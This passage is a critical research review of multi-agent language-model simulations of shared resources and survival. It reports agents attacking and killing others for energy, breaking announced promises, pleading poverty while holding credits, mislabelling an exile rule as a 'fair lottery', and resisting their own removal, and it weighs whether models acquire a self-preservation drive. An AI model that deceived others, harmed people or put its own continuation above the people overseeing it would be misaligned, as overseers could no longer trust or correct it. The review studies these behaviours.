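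In the fast-breeding lake, the choice of model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival time, compared with 2 percent for the share of altruists. In the slow-breeding lake, the share of altruists had no clear overall effect, but its effect differed between models. Agents could revise the altruistic or selfish beliefs they started with, so this is a milder test of selfishness than GovSim's newcomer, which had standing instructions. Gupta and colleagues also ended a run at the first death, so a short run can mean either that the lake was empty or that one agent starved while the stock was still healthy.

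### Norms, promises and lies

Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which ones helped groups last. With neither voting nor information about how others were doing, groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds out of a possible 50. That information alone raised the average only to 17.6 rounds, while voting alone raised it to 27.1. With voting alone, groups that started out selfish lasted 38.2 rounds. Learning from successful neighbors probably helped less because the agent with the most fish in a given month may be the one that is overfishing.

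The vote did not help every model equally. Groups of GPT-4o agents that could vote but not learn from each other lasted only 16.7 rounds, about half as long as groups of the other two models compared. A shared norm only shows the agents what the majority prefers. They still have to choose a good norm and change it when the lake changes, and Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-4o hardly adjusted its norms over time.

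In Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, agents can also attack each other, and the shared resource, a biosphere, never regrows. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini each own ordinary industry, green industry and military force. Each turn, every unit of ordinary industry uses up one unit of the biosphere, as does every unit of military force beyond the agent's amount of green industry. If the biosphere runs out within 40 turns, everyone loses. The researchers falsely told the agents that green industry could restore the biosphere.

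When agents could not see what their neighbors owned, 39 of 48 runs ended in extinction. Attacks were rare in these runs, so violence was not the main cause. Half of the runs began with at least 6,000 units, enough to supply the agents' starting industry, which uses 100 units per turn, for 60 turns. At least 15 of the extinctions must have occurred in this half, and the agents could have avoided them by keeping their industry and military small enough or by converting ordinary industry to green. The researchers made the false claim in every run, so how much it contributed is unknown.

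Letting agents see their neighbors' holdings reduced extinction but almost tripled the number of attacks. Bhandary and colleagues then let agents announce whom they would attack next. Among runs with the larger starting stocks, the share ending in extinction fell from 40 to 7 percent, but the reported survival rate of individual agents also fell, from 65 to 35 percent. The 65 percent apparently includes agents that were still alive when the biosphere ran out, since only 60 percent of the runs without announcements avoided extinction. Announcements therefore helped preserve the resource without making the agents safer from each other.

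Agents without permission to lie did something other than what they had announced 44 percent of the time, and agents with permission did so 65 percent of the time. Bhandary and colleagues count all of these as lies, even when an agent announced an attack and then held back. Some of those agents may have changed their minds once they saw the new situation. At most about 2 percent of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack, the clearest form of betrayal.

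Lying did not make the resource more likely to collapse. Groups allowed to lie preserved somewhat more of the biosphere, and there were no extinctions when agents could see how often each neighbor had kept its word. In runs that began with 10,000 units, accurately telling agents how much of the resource was left reduced the share they preserved from 73 to 57 percent, presumably because they could see that there was plenty.

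### Laws that agents write for themselves

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let GovSim agents write laws that the program enforces. These laws are stronger than norms and promises, which agents can ignore or break. Rehm also made it possible for the fishers to starve. Each of the five needs 7 fish a round, covers any shortfall from its savings, and dies when its savings are too small to cover it.

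After each harvest, the agents talk, and each may propose one law, written as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, fine agents that exceed the limit, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member. The software tests the law on a copy of the world and rejects it if, for example, it creates resources from nothing or sets a catch limit so low that an agent would starve. The agent that proposed a rejected law gets up to two chances to fix it. The other agents then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a preview of its immediate effects. If a majority votes for it, the law runs in every later round until the agents repeal it.

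Rehm compared groups with and without this power in three lakes. One holds 100 fish throughout, while the others start at 100 but shrink to 65 or 56 within a few rounds. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B, played each condition five times, for 40 runs per condition. A run succeeds if the game lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves. Exile does not count as a loss, so a group can succeed after throwing out four of its five members, which makes the last column of the table a useful check.

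| Final size of lake | Yield and need per round | Condition | Successful runs | Average number of agents alive in round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 and 35 | No laws | 52.5% | 3.12 |
| 100 | 50 and 35 | Self-rule | 75.0% | 3.98 |
| 65 | 32.5 and 35 | No laws | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| 65 | 32.5 and 35 | Self-rule | 5.0% | 0.62 |
| 56 | 28 and 35 | No laws | 0% | 0.45 |
| 56 | 28 and 35 | Self-rule | 2.5% | 0.45 |
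| 56 | 28 and 35 | Self-rule with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| 56 | 28 and 35 | One agent decides on all laws | 15.0% | 0.47 |
| 56 | 28 and 35 | Self-rule with a stocked treasury | 27.5% | 1.40 |

The gain from self-rule in the large lake is promising but uncertain. Rehm matched each run with laws to one without. The outcomes differed in 15 of the 40 pairs, and 12 of those favored self-rule. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5 percent of the time (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to .211, well above the usual threshold of .05.

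The effect of laws also varied by model. Without laws, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents overfished in every round and emptied the large lake after fewer than three rounds on average. With laws, four of their five runs succeeded. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, with one successful run instead of three.

Mistral Large 3 had no successes either way, for a different reason. In its runs without laws, the agents never took more than the lake could replace, so the lake was full before every harvest. But agents starved because they caught less than they needed, and on average only 1.6 of the five were alive at the end. These runs would have received a perfect score on a measure based only on the stock.

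GovSim originally counted a harvest as overuse only if one agent took more than the whole group could sustainably take. Such harvests have become rare. They made up 10.8 percent of GPT-4o's harvests in 2024 and more than 30 percent for several weaker models, but never more than about 1 percent in Rehm's runs. In those runs, the five agents' combined catch still exceeded the sustainable limit in about a fifth of rounds in the large lake and in more than half in the smallest. Overharvesting now seems to come mostly from several agents each taking moderately too much.

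In the shrinking lakes, self-rule made little difference. The lake that ends at 65 was meant to be just survivable for all five if the group saw the decline coming and saved the extra fish from the early rounds to cover the later shortage. Only two of 40 groups succeeded, with or without laws.

### When the lake cannot feed everyone

Once the smallest lake has shrunk to 56 fish, it can sustain a catch of 28 a round, which feeds four agents at 7 fish each. If five agents each keep taking 7, the stock falls to 42 and then to 14, enough for only two of them. Someone therefore had to go without, but most of the deaths were avoidable. Since the software rejected any catch limit that would starve an agent, exile was the only law that could reduce what the group needed.

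In the smallest lake, the agents proposed 118 laws whose previews named members who would be removed, and passed two of them. Of the 118, 91 would have removed two or more agents at once. Members facing removal voted in favor 6 percent of the time, and those who would have stayed did so only 18 percent of the time. Self-preservation can explain why agents facing removal refused, but not why most votes from agents who would have benefited were also not in favor.

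Only one of the 40 groups in this condition reached the end without starvation, and it did so by removing four of its five members. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed the law, which removed the agent itself, and three of the four removed members voted for it. A note in the law's code described the selection as a fair lottery, but the program ranked the members by how long they had been in the game.

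To find out what made such laws fail, Rehm took one from an earlier run, changed when it would remove a member, and put it to a vote again. Approval was 8.3 percent when the removal was immediate and the preview named the member to be removed, but 54.7 percent when the removal would happen only if the stock fell further. Two thirds of the voters who saw the summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of this group had noticed it.

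A follow-up tested the effects of delay and naming separately. Approval was 15 percent for an immediate removal without a name and 33 percent for a delayed removal with one, so both factors mattered, but delay mattered more. Naming the victim made a large difference mainly when the victim was the voter, lowering support for a delayed removal from 54 to 15 percent, compared with a drop from 56 to 51 percent when the victim was someone else.

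These agents' selfishness is hard to judge because their votes depend so much on wording. In a separate set of votes under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34 percent of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. The note about duty also promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so, as Rehm acknowledges, the increase overstates the effect of appealing to duty alone. An instruction that removal required a proven violation and a prior warning reduced support for exiling others by 28 percentage points, while stating that the exile would die reduced it by only 10.

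Passing a delayed law also doesn't guarantee that a group will be rescued. Agents enacted 66 of these laws across all of Rehm's experiments, but the group later removed someone in only 24 cases. Acting early seems to help. All seven groups that first removed a member in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until about the middle of the game or later. However, these numbers are small, and groups that act early may be healthier to begin with.

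Extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers, raised the success rate in the smallest lake from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. The agents passed 62 percent of proposed laws instead of 24 percent, including many more laws that removed members, and all 11 successful groups had reduced their membership. Giving one agent the power to enact laws without a vote helped less, with six successes. Every exile law then passed, but the agent in charge proposed too few laws, and these groups enacted only 3.3 per run, compared with 10.6 with extended reasoning.

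A treasury of 100 units also produced 11 successes, and ten of those groups kept all five members. The success rate was the same as with extended reasoning, but more agents survived. Of the 200 agents that started in each condition, about 56 were alive in round 12 with the treasury and 33 with extended reasoning.

The lake falls short by 7 fish a round, so the treasury's 100 units could cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. No one had to starve or leave, but the agents had to pass a law to share out the treasury and keep their catches low enough for the lake to recover. Scarcity alone therefore does not explain why 29 groups failed despite a full treasury. Groups of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents kept all five members alive in every run. GPT-5.4 Nano agents did not produce a single valid law, and all of their groups failed. Most of the eight models are small or mid-sized, so it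 is unknown how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

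## Language-model agents that must gather energy to survive

The fishers in GovSim can always reach the lake, but agents in the simulations below also have to find food or water before their energy runs out. In nearly all runs, the agents use the same language model, so differences between models cannot explain why some agents die and others survive.

### Plenty and famine in one world

Masumori and Ikegami gave their agents rules but no goal. They told the agents how much energy each action used, that a food source held 50 units of energy, and that an agent without energy would die. They also told the agents they could "attack and kill other agents" to take their energy.

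A population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially for 200 steps, with few deaths, when food was plentiful and sharing and attacking were switched off. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the agents have an intrinsic drive to reproduce, but reproduction was one of only a few available actions, and an agent with hundreds of units of energy had little else to use it for.

The researchers then allowed sharing and attacks and capped the population at 60. Over 1,000 steps, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents kept trying to reproduce and shared little.

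In their famine test, two agents had 20 units each and no food. They ran it with the usual prompt and again with one sentence added: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows the number of trials, out of six, in which an agent attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked, usual prompt | Shared, usual prompt | Attacked, "game" | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
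| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masumori and Ikegami report percentages, such as an 83.3 percent attack rate for GPT-4o, without giving the number of trials. But every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations fit six trials exactly. For example, one trial with three gifts and five with none would produce the reported average of 0.5 gifts and standard deviation of 1.22.

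### Whether the attacks show a survival instinct

The agents were not told to stay alive, so Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models pick up survival instincts from human writing. They also argue that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" version because it had responded to the usual version as a real threat.

Six trials is a small sample for this conclusion. If the added sentence made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would turn up about 8 percent of the time. Across the three models that ever attacked, the number of trials with attacks fell from 11 of 18 to 4 of 18, which would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time. The added sentence therefore probably affects how often models attack, though it made no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

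It is less clear what the effect means, because a model that plays whatever part the text seems to call for would also act differently once the text is about a game. The sentence does not change the energy, the food or the danger. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models played the same game differently when it was framed differently. In Rehm's votes, a short note about duty or self-interest swung agents for or against their own removal.

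A prompt's wording can also lead agents to attack their own type. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a prompt stressed an agent's own survival and reproduction but did not ask it to fight others of its type. One agent still decided that a neighbor of the same type was its most dangerous rival and attacked it without provocation. The neighbor never hit back, and a coalition of other agents later killed the attacker.

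Masumori and Ikegami found that replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" made little difference. But all three versions kept the option to get energy by attacking and the warning of death.

The prompt also made killing look useful. It was the same in every experiment, so agents were told that there was food on the grid even in the famine test. An agent with 20 units of energy can make 10 moves in search of that food, or about 20 if it takes a neighbor's 20 units. Once a model assumes that it is supposed to stay alive, ordinary planning could lead it to attack. The assumption still matters because nobody asked the model to make it.

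Other results do not fit well with the idea of a general instinct. Five of the eight models never attacked, and GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared in any of its 12 trials. Masumori and Ikegami count self-preservation, generosity and reproduction as survival-oriented behavior, so almost anything an agent does would support their view.

They also asked single agents to fetch a treasure. When the path was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always went for it. When the path led through poison that would soon kill them, they did so in only two of six trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time but got only about half as far as on the safe path, presumably because they died on the way. The agents that turned back may have done so just because dying would have prevented them from delivering the treasure.

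In one of Akkil and colleagues' worlds, run on GPT-5-mini, all the agents were dead after seven days. According to Fortune (2026), they died because they forgot to prioritize their own survival.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) later gave six agents internet access and a real monthly budget, and counted an agent as dead if it spent it all. They first removed or reversed default instructions in the agents' software, including one against self-preservation, so what these agents do to stay alive is weak evidence about models that still have such instructions.

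The famine test suggests that some models adopt survival as their goal when a prompt describes energy, death and killing and gives no other goal. Whether this is an instinct or a role matters for predicting behavior, because a single sentence in the prompt can change a role. All eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and no published study appears to have repeated the test with models from 2026.

### Trade under rising upkeep

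In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Ivan Pasichnyk put 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a 9 by 9 grid where food regrew. Each turn, an agent could gather food, move, rest, train, attack or propose a trade. Pasichnyk raised each agent's upkeep from 2 to 7 units of food per turn and left the food supply unchanged.

The number of trades peaked at an upkeep of 5. Pasichnyk compares this to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, which holds that people and animals perform best under moderate stress. The table also gives two rates that adjust for game length and the number of living agents.

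| Upkeep | Turns played | Survivors out of 16 | Completed trades | Trades per turn | Trades per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 60 | 3 | 11 | 0.18 | 1.7 |
| 2 (second run) | 60 | 4 | 12 | 0.20 | not reported |
| 4 | 60 | 2 | 12 | 0.20 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 60 | 2 | 29 | 0.48 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 58 | 1 | 16 | 0.28 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 20 | 1 | 8 | 0.40 | 4.0 |

When upkeep rose from 5 to 7, the total number of trades fell by almost three quarters, but trades per turn fell by only a sixth. Most of the drop in the total came from the game ending after 20 turns, when only one agent was left. Agents made more than twice as many trades per action at an upkeep of 7 as at an upkeep of 2.

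They also proposed trades more often than at any other level, in 9.5 percent of their actions compared with 8.4 percent at an upkeep of 5. But only about 8 of 19 proposals succeeded, compared with 29 of 35 at an upkeep of 5. Perhaps too few agents had anything to spare.

The peak comes from a single run. Two runs at an upkeep of 2 produced 11 and 12 trades, which Pasichnyk takes as a sign that results vary little, but both used the same random seed. Three earlier runs with the same upkeep and number of food sites produced 0, 4 and 37 trades. These are not exact repeats, because all used an older version of the program and some used another seed, but their trade counts differ by more than the highest and lowest points on the curve do.

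Trades are also a doubtful measure of cooperation, because both sides can gain at once without either making a sacrifice for the other. The run with the most trades also had the highest share of attacks, at 14.6 percent of all actions.

In another run, Pasichnyk kept the upkeep at 2 and let agents compete for mates. No agent attacked another in 40 turns, and 12 of 19 agents survived, including those born during the run. Pasichnyk credits the competition for mates, but the grid, the length of the game and the list of actions had changed too.

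### What sharing can do when there is too little

Pasichnyk's eight food sites each grew back by 3 units per turn, so the grid supplied at most 24 units per turn. The 16 agents needed 32 units per turn at the lowest upkeep and 112 at the highest. Shortage alone would therefore have killed some of them at every upkeep level once their savings ran out. The largest number of agents the food could support is 24 divided by the upkeep per agent.

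| Upkeep | Most agents the food could support | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 |

Better behavior could have saved at most eight or nine more agents at an upkeep of 2, and at most two more at an upkeep of 7. These limits assume that agents gather everything that grows.

Sharing equally would not have achieved this. If 16 agents split 24 units of food each turn, each gets 1.5 but needs 2. If each starts with 20 units saved, all of them die after 40 turns, although the food could have supported 12 of them indefinitely. To save 12, the group has to let four go without before the savings run out. Equal sharing can therefore turn a partial shortage into extinction unless the group also decides who goes without, which Rehm's fishers mostly refused to do.

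In the famine test, no food ever arrives, and the two agents have 40 units of energy between them. This is enough for a combined 40 steps of standing still, however they divide it. If food did arrive after 30 steps, equal shares would save neither agent, but one could survive with 35 units if the other kept only 5. The survivor could get the extra energy through a gift or by killing the other agent.

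Sharing does the most good when there is just enough for everyone, as in Mohammadi and Yavari's scarcest setting, where the four agents needed 10 more units between them to survive and the shared battery held exactly 10. The totals reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku imply that its agents emptied the battery in all ten runs, yet on average only 1.8 of the four survived. An agent could draw up to 5 units at a time, so two agents could take everything. Each would then have had 2.5 units more than it needed, enough to save one of the others.

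In ten runs of Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, agents using Claude 3.5 Haiku never gave power away, even though sharing could have saved another agent. The same version of the model shared in five of six famine trials, where sharing could not save anyone. Two differences between the simulations may explain this. Mohammadi and Yavari told their agents that survival was their primary goal, and an agent could give power only if it and the recipient had gone to the same table. Whatever the reason, a model's generosity in one survival simulation is a poor guide to its generosity in another.

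### Deaths in the midst of plenty

More resources do not necessarily keep agents alive. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a desert where a central source supplied about 37 units of water per step. Each agent used 1, 2 or 3 units per step, depending on the run, so the group needed 25, 50 or 75. In the runs for which the paper reports survival by water use, three of the 25 agents survived all 300 steps when each used 1 unit per step, and none did when each used 2 or 3.

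At the lowest upkeep, 22 agents died even though there was more than enough water for everyone. A scripted agent with perfect navigation lasted all 300 steps, so survival was possible. The language-model agents could see only two cells in each direction on a 50 by 50 grid, so many may never have found the water or may have wandered away from it. They could also attack each other. Ng and colleagues were studying how agents rewrite their descriptions of themselves, and they do not report what killed each one.

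In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents can give energy to their neighbors, take it from them, and leave written notes for others. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or reaches an age of 100 steps, so a population lasts only if its members reproduce. The table shows how long populations of DeepSeek agents lasted on average over five runs of at most 3,000 steps each.

| Food | Other conditions | Average steps survived |
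|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Standard | 1,671 |
| Scarce | Agents cannot read notes | 2,251 |
| Scarce | Agents remember 20 steps instead of one | 755 |
| Plentiful | Agents remember 20 steps instead of one | 419 |
| Scarce | Prompt encourages creativity | 108 |

The creative agents wrote many notes, gathered little food and hardly ever reproduced. Their populations lasted barely longer than a single lifetime, even without other agents taking their food.

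The agents' memory also differed between the plentiful-food and standard conditions, so comparing the two directly is misleading. When memory is the same, populations with plentiful food still died out sooner, after 419 steps instead of 755. The paper suggests that agents with plenty to eat defended territory instead of cooperating, and that moderate scarcity encourages them to work together. But it tested only two levels of food, which is too few to show a peak at moderate scarcity. Hansen and colleagues also found no simple pattern. When they halved the number of jobs agents could do to earn energy, larger models shut down sooner, while small ones stayed active throughout.

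In *TerraLingua*, the populations that lasted longest were those whose agents could not read each other's notes. Aggression was most common among these agents, who also helped each other least, so aggression does not explain which populations died out early.

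## Simulations that mix different AI models

Simulations that mix language models can show whether one model's agents survive a collapse that kills another's, which simulations with a single model cannot. The greedy newcomer in GovSim differed from the other agents only in its instructions, but the agents in the simulations below run on different models. The main questions are which agents die and whether they would also have died if every agent had run on their model.

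### How agents earn energy in Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues ran four of their five worlds on a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini) and the fifth on a mix of all four. Every world had the same ten characters, such as Kade the risk researcher and Flora the resource strategist, and only the models changed.

An agent's energy falls constantly. To recharge, the agent has to go home and spend credits, the world's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its recent achievements at a regular event, where the agents vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give each other credits, or steal up to ten at a time. Every prompt includes a warning in capital letters that an agent will die if its energy reaches zero.

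Agents in these worlds depend on each other to survive because their votes decide who earns credits, even though there is no lake or pasture to exhaust. All ten agents survived for 15 days under the same rules in both the Claude and the Gemini worlds, so scarcity did not make any of the 27 deaths in the other three worlds inevitable.

### Crime and death in the five worlds

The crime figures in the table come from a blog post by Akkil and colleagues. The figures are counts of successful punches, thefts and acts of arson.

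| World | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Cause of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | No deaths |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | No deaths |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Lack of energy or removal by vote |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Lack of energy or removal by vote |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Lack of energy |

A low crime rate does not show that a population can keep itself alive. The whole population died out in a world with almost no crime, even though everyone survived in the world with the most crime.

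The GPT-5-mini agents starved. They never voted on a proposal, and they declared only one of 90 possible relationships. Akkil and colleagues report that these agents neglected survival, which looks like a failure of basic skills rather than of cooperation. But the group may also have failed to keep the grant system going, because an agent that has spent its three starting credits can recharge only if others vote for its work or give it credits. The number of grants in each world would help separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report it.

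On the first day in the Grok world, Blackbox punched Anchor, who hit back at once, and about an hour later Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits. A punch cannot kill in this simulation, but violence could have contributed to the deaths indirectly. A theft takes credits that the victim needs for recharging, and a fire closes a building for four hours, so the owner of a burning home cannot recharge there.

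The reported times of extinction, four days in the Grok world and seven in the GPT-5-mini world, are not conclusive either. In the paper by Akkil and colleagues, the daily count of suspicious actions still rises on the sixth calendar date in the Grok world and on the seventh in the GPT-5-mini world. Calendar dates are only a rough guide, because the table covers 17 dates for 15-day runs. Still, the two populations may have lasted about equally long, as they would if both had only used up their starting energy and credits.

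The Gemini agents committed robbery and arson, but they also helped each other. They gave away an average of 1.40 credits per agent per day, compared with 0.81 in the Claude world. The mixed world had the highest rate, at 4.44, but still lost seven agents, so a high rate of giving did not guarantee survival.

The Claude world had no crime, but it did have some free-riding. Akkil and colleagues checked appeals for help against the record of every agent's credits. They found 18 cases in the Claude world in which an agent claimed to have no credits and asked another agent for one while it still had some. There were seven such cases in the mixed world, four in the Grok world and three in the Gemini world. An appeal to five agents counts as five cases, so the 18 cases come from only a handful of episodes, none of which led to a death.

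### Who died in the mixed world

The mixed world had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. Akkil and colleagues do not list the seven that died. Late in the run, however, the two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, published a letter welcoming a new agent that they expected to become the fourth member of a group of three. The new agent never appeared, and three agents were alive at the end, so Kade and Lovely must both have survived. The dead were therefore seven of the eight agents that ran on other models.

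If the three survivors had been chosen at random from the ten agents, both Claude agents would have been among them about 7 percent of the time. This suggests that Claude agents may be better at surviving in mixed groups, but a single run is not enough to establish that.

Comparing each model's survival in the mixed world with its survival in its single-model world is more informative. The Grok and GPT-5-mini populations died out on their own, so their losses in the mixed world are not surprising. But all ten Gemini agents survived in the Gemini world, and at least two of the three in the mixed world died. If every agent had fared as its model did alone, five agents would have survived the mixed world instead of three. This is the best evidence in the study that mixing models affected which agents survived, though it rests on two or three deaths.

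One of these Gemini agents, Mira, may have died because agents voted to remove it. Akkil and colleagues describe how, after governance and Mira's relationship with Flora broke down, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site that cites The Guardian, other agents had drafted an "agent removal act" out of concern about behavior in the town, and 70 percent voted to delete Mira. Nobody died in the Gemini world, so this must have happened in the mixed world or in a run whose results the company has not reported. If it was the mixed world, Mira died because of the vote, not from starvation.

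The causes of the other deaths are unknown. Horizon, a GPT-5-mini agent, probably died early, since it took only about 200 actions, compared with Kade's 4,122. That estimate is based on Horizon's four crimes, which the paper gives as 2 percent of its actions.

The deaths may also explain why crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then leveled off. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 crimes the paper counts for this world, so crime would have nearly stopped once both were dead. The paper instead suggests that the agents had either reached a natural limit or developed some restraint. According to the blog post, crime leveled off when seven agents had died. The blog post reports 352 crimes in total, well above the paper's 237, and neither source explains the difference.

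### Whether Claude agents learned coercion

Akkil and colleagues claim that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but took up intimidation and theft when mixed with other models, and that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. They call this normative drift. If they are right, testing a model in isolation would not be enough to predict how it behaves among other models.

The evidence is three acts by one Claude agent, Kade. On the tenth day, after Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and twice burned the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no crimes in about 4,000 actions.

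Retaliation explains this at least as well as learning does. All of Kade's crimes were against the agent that had burned its home. Nobody committed arson in the Claude world, so Kade had nothing to avenge there. Kade also took only 1,826 actions in that world. Even if it had been just as likely to commit a crime with each action as in the other world, it would have had about a 26 percent chance of committing none.

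A better test would put a scripted arsonist into a world of Claude agents. If the Claude agents retaliated there too, retaliation could explain Kade's behavior in the mixed world without any norms learned from other models. Agents that had picked up a norm would probably start stealing from agents that had not harmed them.

The drop in crime is larger among Grok agents, whose crimes made up 4.6 percent of their actions in their own world and 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of a law-abiding majority, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the majority in that world as having a high rate of violations.

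Another reason the three Grok agents in the mixed world committed fewer crimes may be that their instructions called for less conflict. In that world, Gemini agents instead played the conflict mediator, the resource strategist and the behavior analyst. The conflict mediator was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and the resource strategist was instructed to build loyalty or destabilize rivals. In the Grok world, the agents in these two roles were involved in the first fights.

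Roles cannot explain all the differences in crime. The Gemini conflict mediator committed only three crimes, and the risk researcher's crime rate was 3.6 percent when it ran on Grok but 0.07 percent when it ran on Claude in the mixed world. Researchers would have to rotate the models through the roles over many runs to separate the effects of role and model.

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and report consistent general patterns, but they give figures for only one representative run per world. Agents in the same run influence each other, so the deaths of all ten Grok agents are closer to one observation than to ten. The models may also not be equally matched, because the researchers chose cheaper models instead of each company's best. The Grok agents used a version without extended reasoning, and extended reasoning had greatly helped some of Rehm's fishers.

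Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, describes the company as an enterprise AI startup, and the company's blog post ends by arguing that autonomous systems need formally verified safety architectures because neural networks cannot reliably constrain themselves. Businesses that accept this argument are potential customers for such systems. To its credit, the company released its prompts and logs, so others could establish the cause of each death without rerunning the simulation.

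### When thinking costs energy

In *The Energy Society*, the differences between models affect survival more directly. Hansen and colleagues put five small open models into one group. Three have about 4 billion parameters each (Gemma4-E4B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B and Qwen3.5-4B), and the other two, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, have 8 billion and 9 billion. The study's "large" models are large only relative to the others in the group.

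In each of 30 rounds, an agent can attempt one job, donate energy or do nothing. The jobs are exam questions that pay 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty, and agents that solve the same job split the reward. Generating T tokens costs a model with S billion parameters

C = 0.015 × T × √S

units of energy. At this rate, 4,000 tokens cost a model with 4 billion parameters 120 units and one with 9 billion parameters 180.

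The researchers told each agent to maximize its own energy in one version and the group's energy in another. They also cut the number of jobs per round from 12 to 6, and separately removed the discussion in which agents recommend actions to each other. The table shows how many rounds agents stayed active, averaged over five runs.

| Goal | Other conditions | Three small models, average | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | All five, out of 150 |
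|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own energy | Standard | 30.0 | 14.0 | 5.2 | 109.2 |
| Own energy | 6 jobs | 30.0 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 106.4 |
| Own energy | No discussion | 30.0 | 27.2 | 15.6 | 132.8 |
| Group's energy | Standard | 27.5 | 19.2 | 10.4 | 112.2 |
| Group's energy | 6 jobs | 27.9 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 107.6 |
| Group's energy | No discussion | 29.7 | 30.0 | 23.6 | 142.8 |

The larger models shut down mainly because they used more tokens. In the standard competitive version, Qwen3.5-9B spent 451 units a round, while the small models spent between 104 and 140. Its price per token was only 1.5 times theirs. At these prices, its spending works out to about 10,000 tokens a round, compared with roughly 3,500 to 4,700 for the small models.

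Hansen and colleagues also ran a version in which model size did not affect the price of tokens, and no agent shut down. However, this change lowered the price for every model, by half for the small ones and by two thirds for the largest, so the result does not show that the size penalty caused the earlier shutdowns.

A fairer comparison would deduct the same amount of energy per token from every model, using the small models' earlier rate. If behavior and energy gains stayed the same as in the version without a size penalty, Qwen3.5-9B would use about 307 units a round and gain about 231, and Qwen3-8B would use about 229 and gain about 200. All three small models would still gain more than they used. The larger models would therefore probably have run out of energy even without a higher rate per token.

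Halving the number of jobs changed little because it did not create a shortage. Five agents could attempt at most five jobs a round, so six jobs were still enough for everyone. Those six jobs offered 3,000 units of energy, nearly three times what the five agents spent per round when they were all active. The agents only had to avoid choosing the same jobs and solve enough of them. In the competitive version, Qwen3.5-9B lasted slightly longer with fewer jobs, but the results varied too much between runs for this difference to be meaningful.

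Agents with the goal of maximizing the group's energy mostly shifted survival time from the small models to the two larger ones. Over five runs, the larger models received 59 donations between them, and no small model received more than three. The larger models together gained more than ten rounds per run, but the small models lost more than seven, so the group gained only three rounds out of a possible 150. Donating energy to revive a member that uses more than it collects keeps it alive only until that energy runs out.

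Removing the discussion helped far more. Without recommendations, agents chose the same job more often, with 21 clashes per run instead of 12.8 in the competitive version, but the energy they saved by not talking more than made up for this. Discussion helped GovSim's fishers avoid overuse without using any of their resources, whereas agents here can coordinate well and still starve because talking uses energy.

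The outcome resembles competitive exclusion, since the agents with the lowest costs outlived the others. But the larger models shut down because they failed to cover their own costs, not because the small models used up the available jobs. New jobs appeared every round, and clashes could only reduce a reward that several agents shared. Hansen and colleagues did not run groups made up entirely of one model, so there is no direct test of whether the larger models would have lasted longer without the small ones. Sabotage does not explain the shutdowns either. When the researchers added an option to make a job worthless for everyone, agents used it only four times across all runs.

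### Diversity and overload

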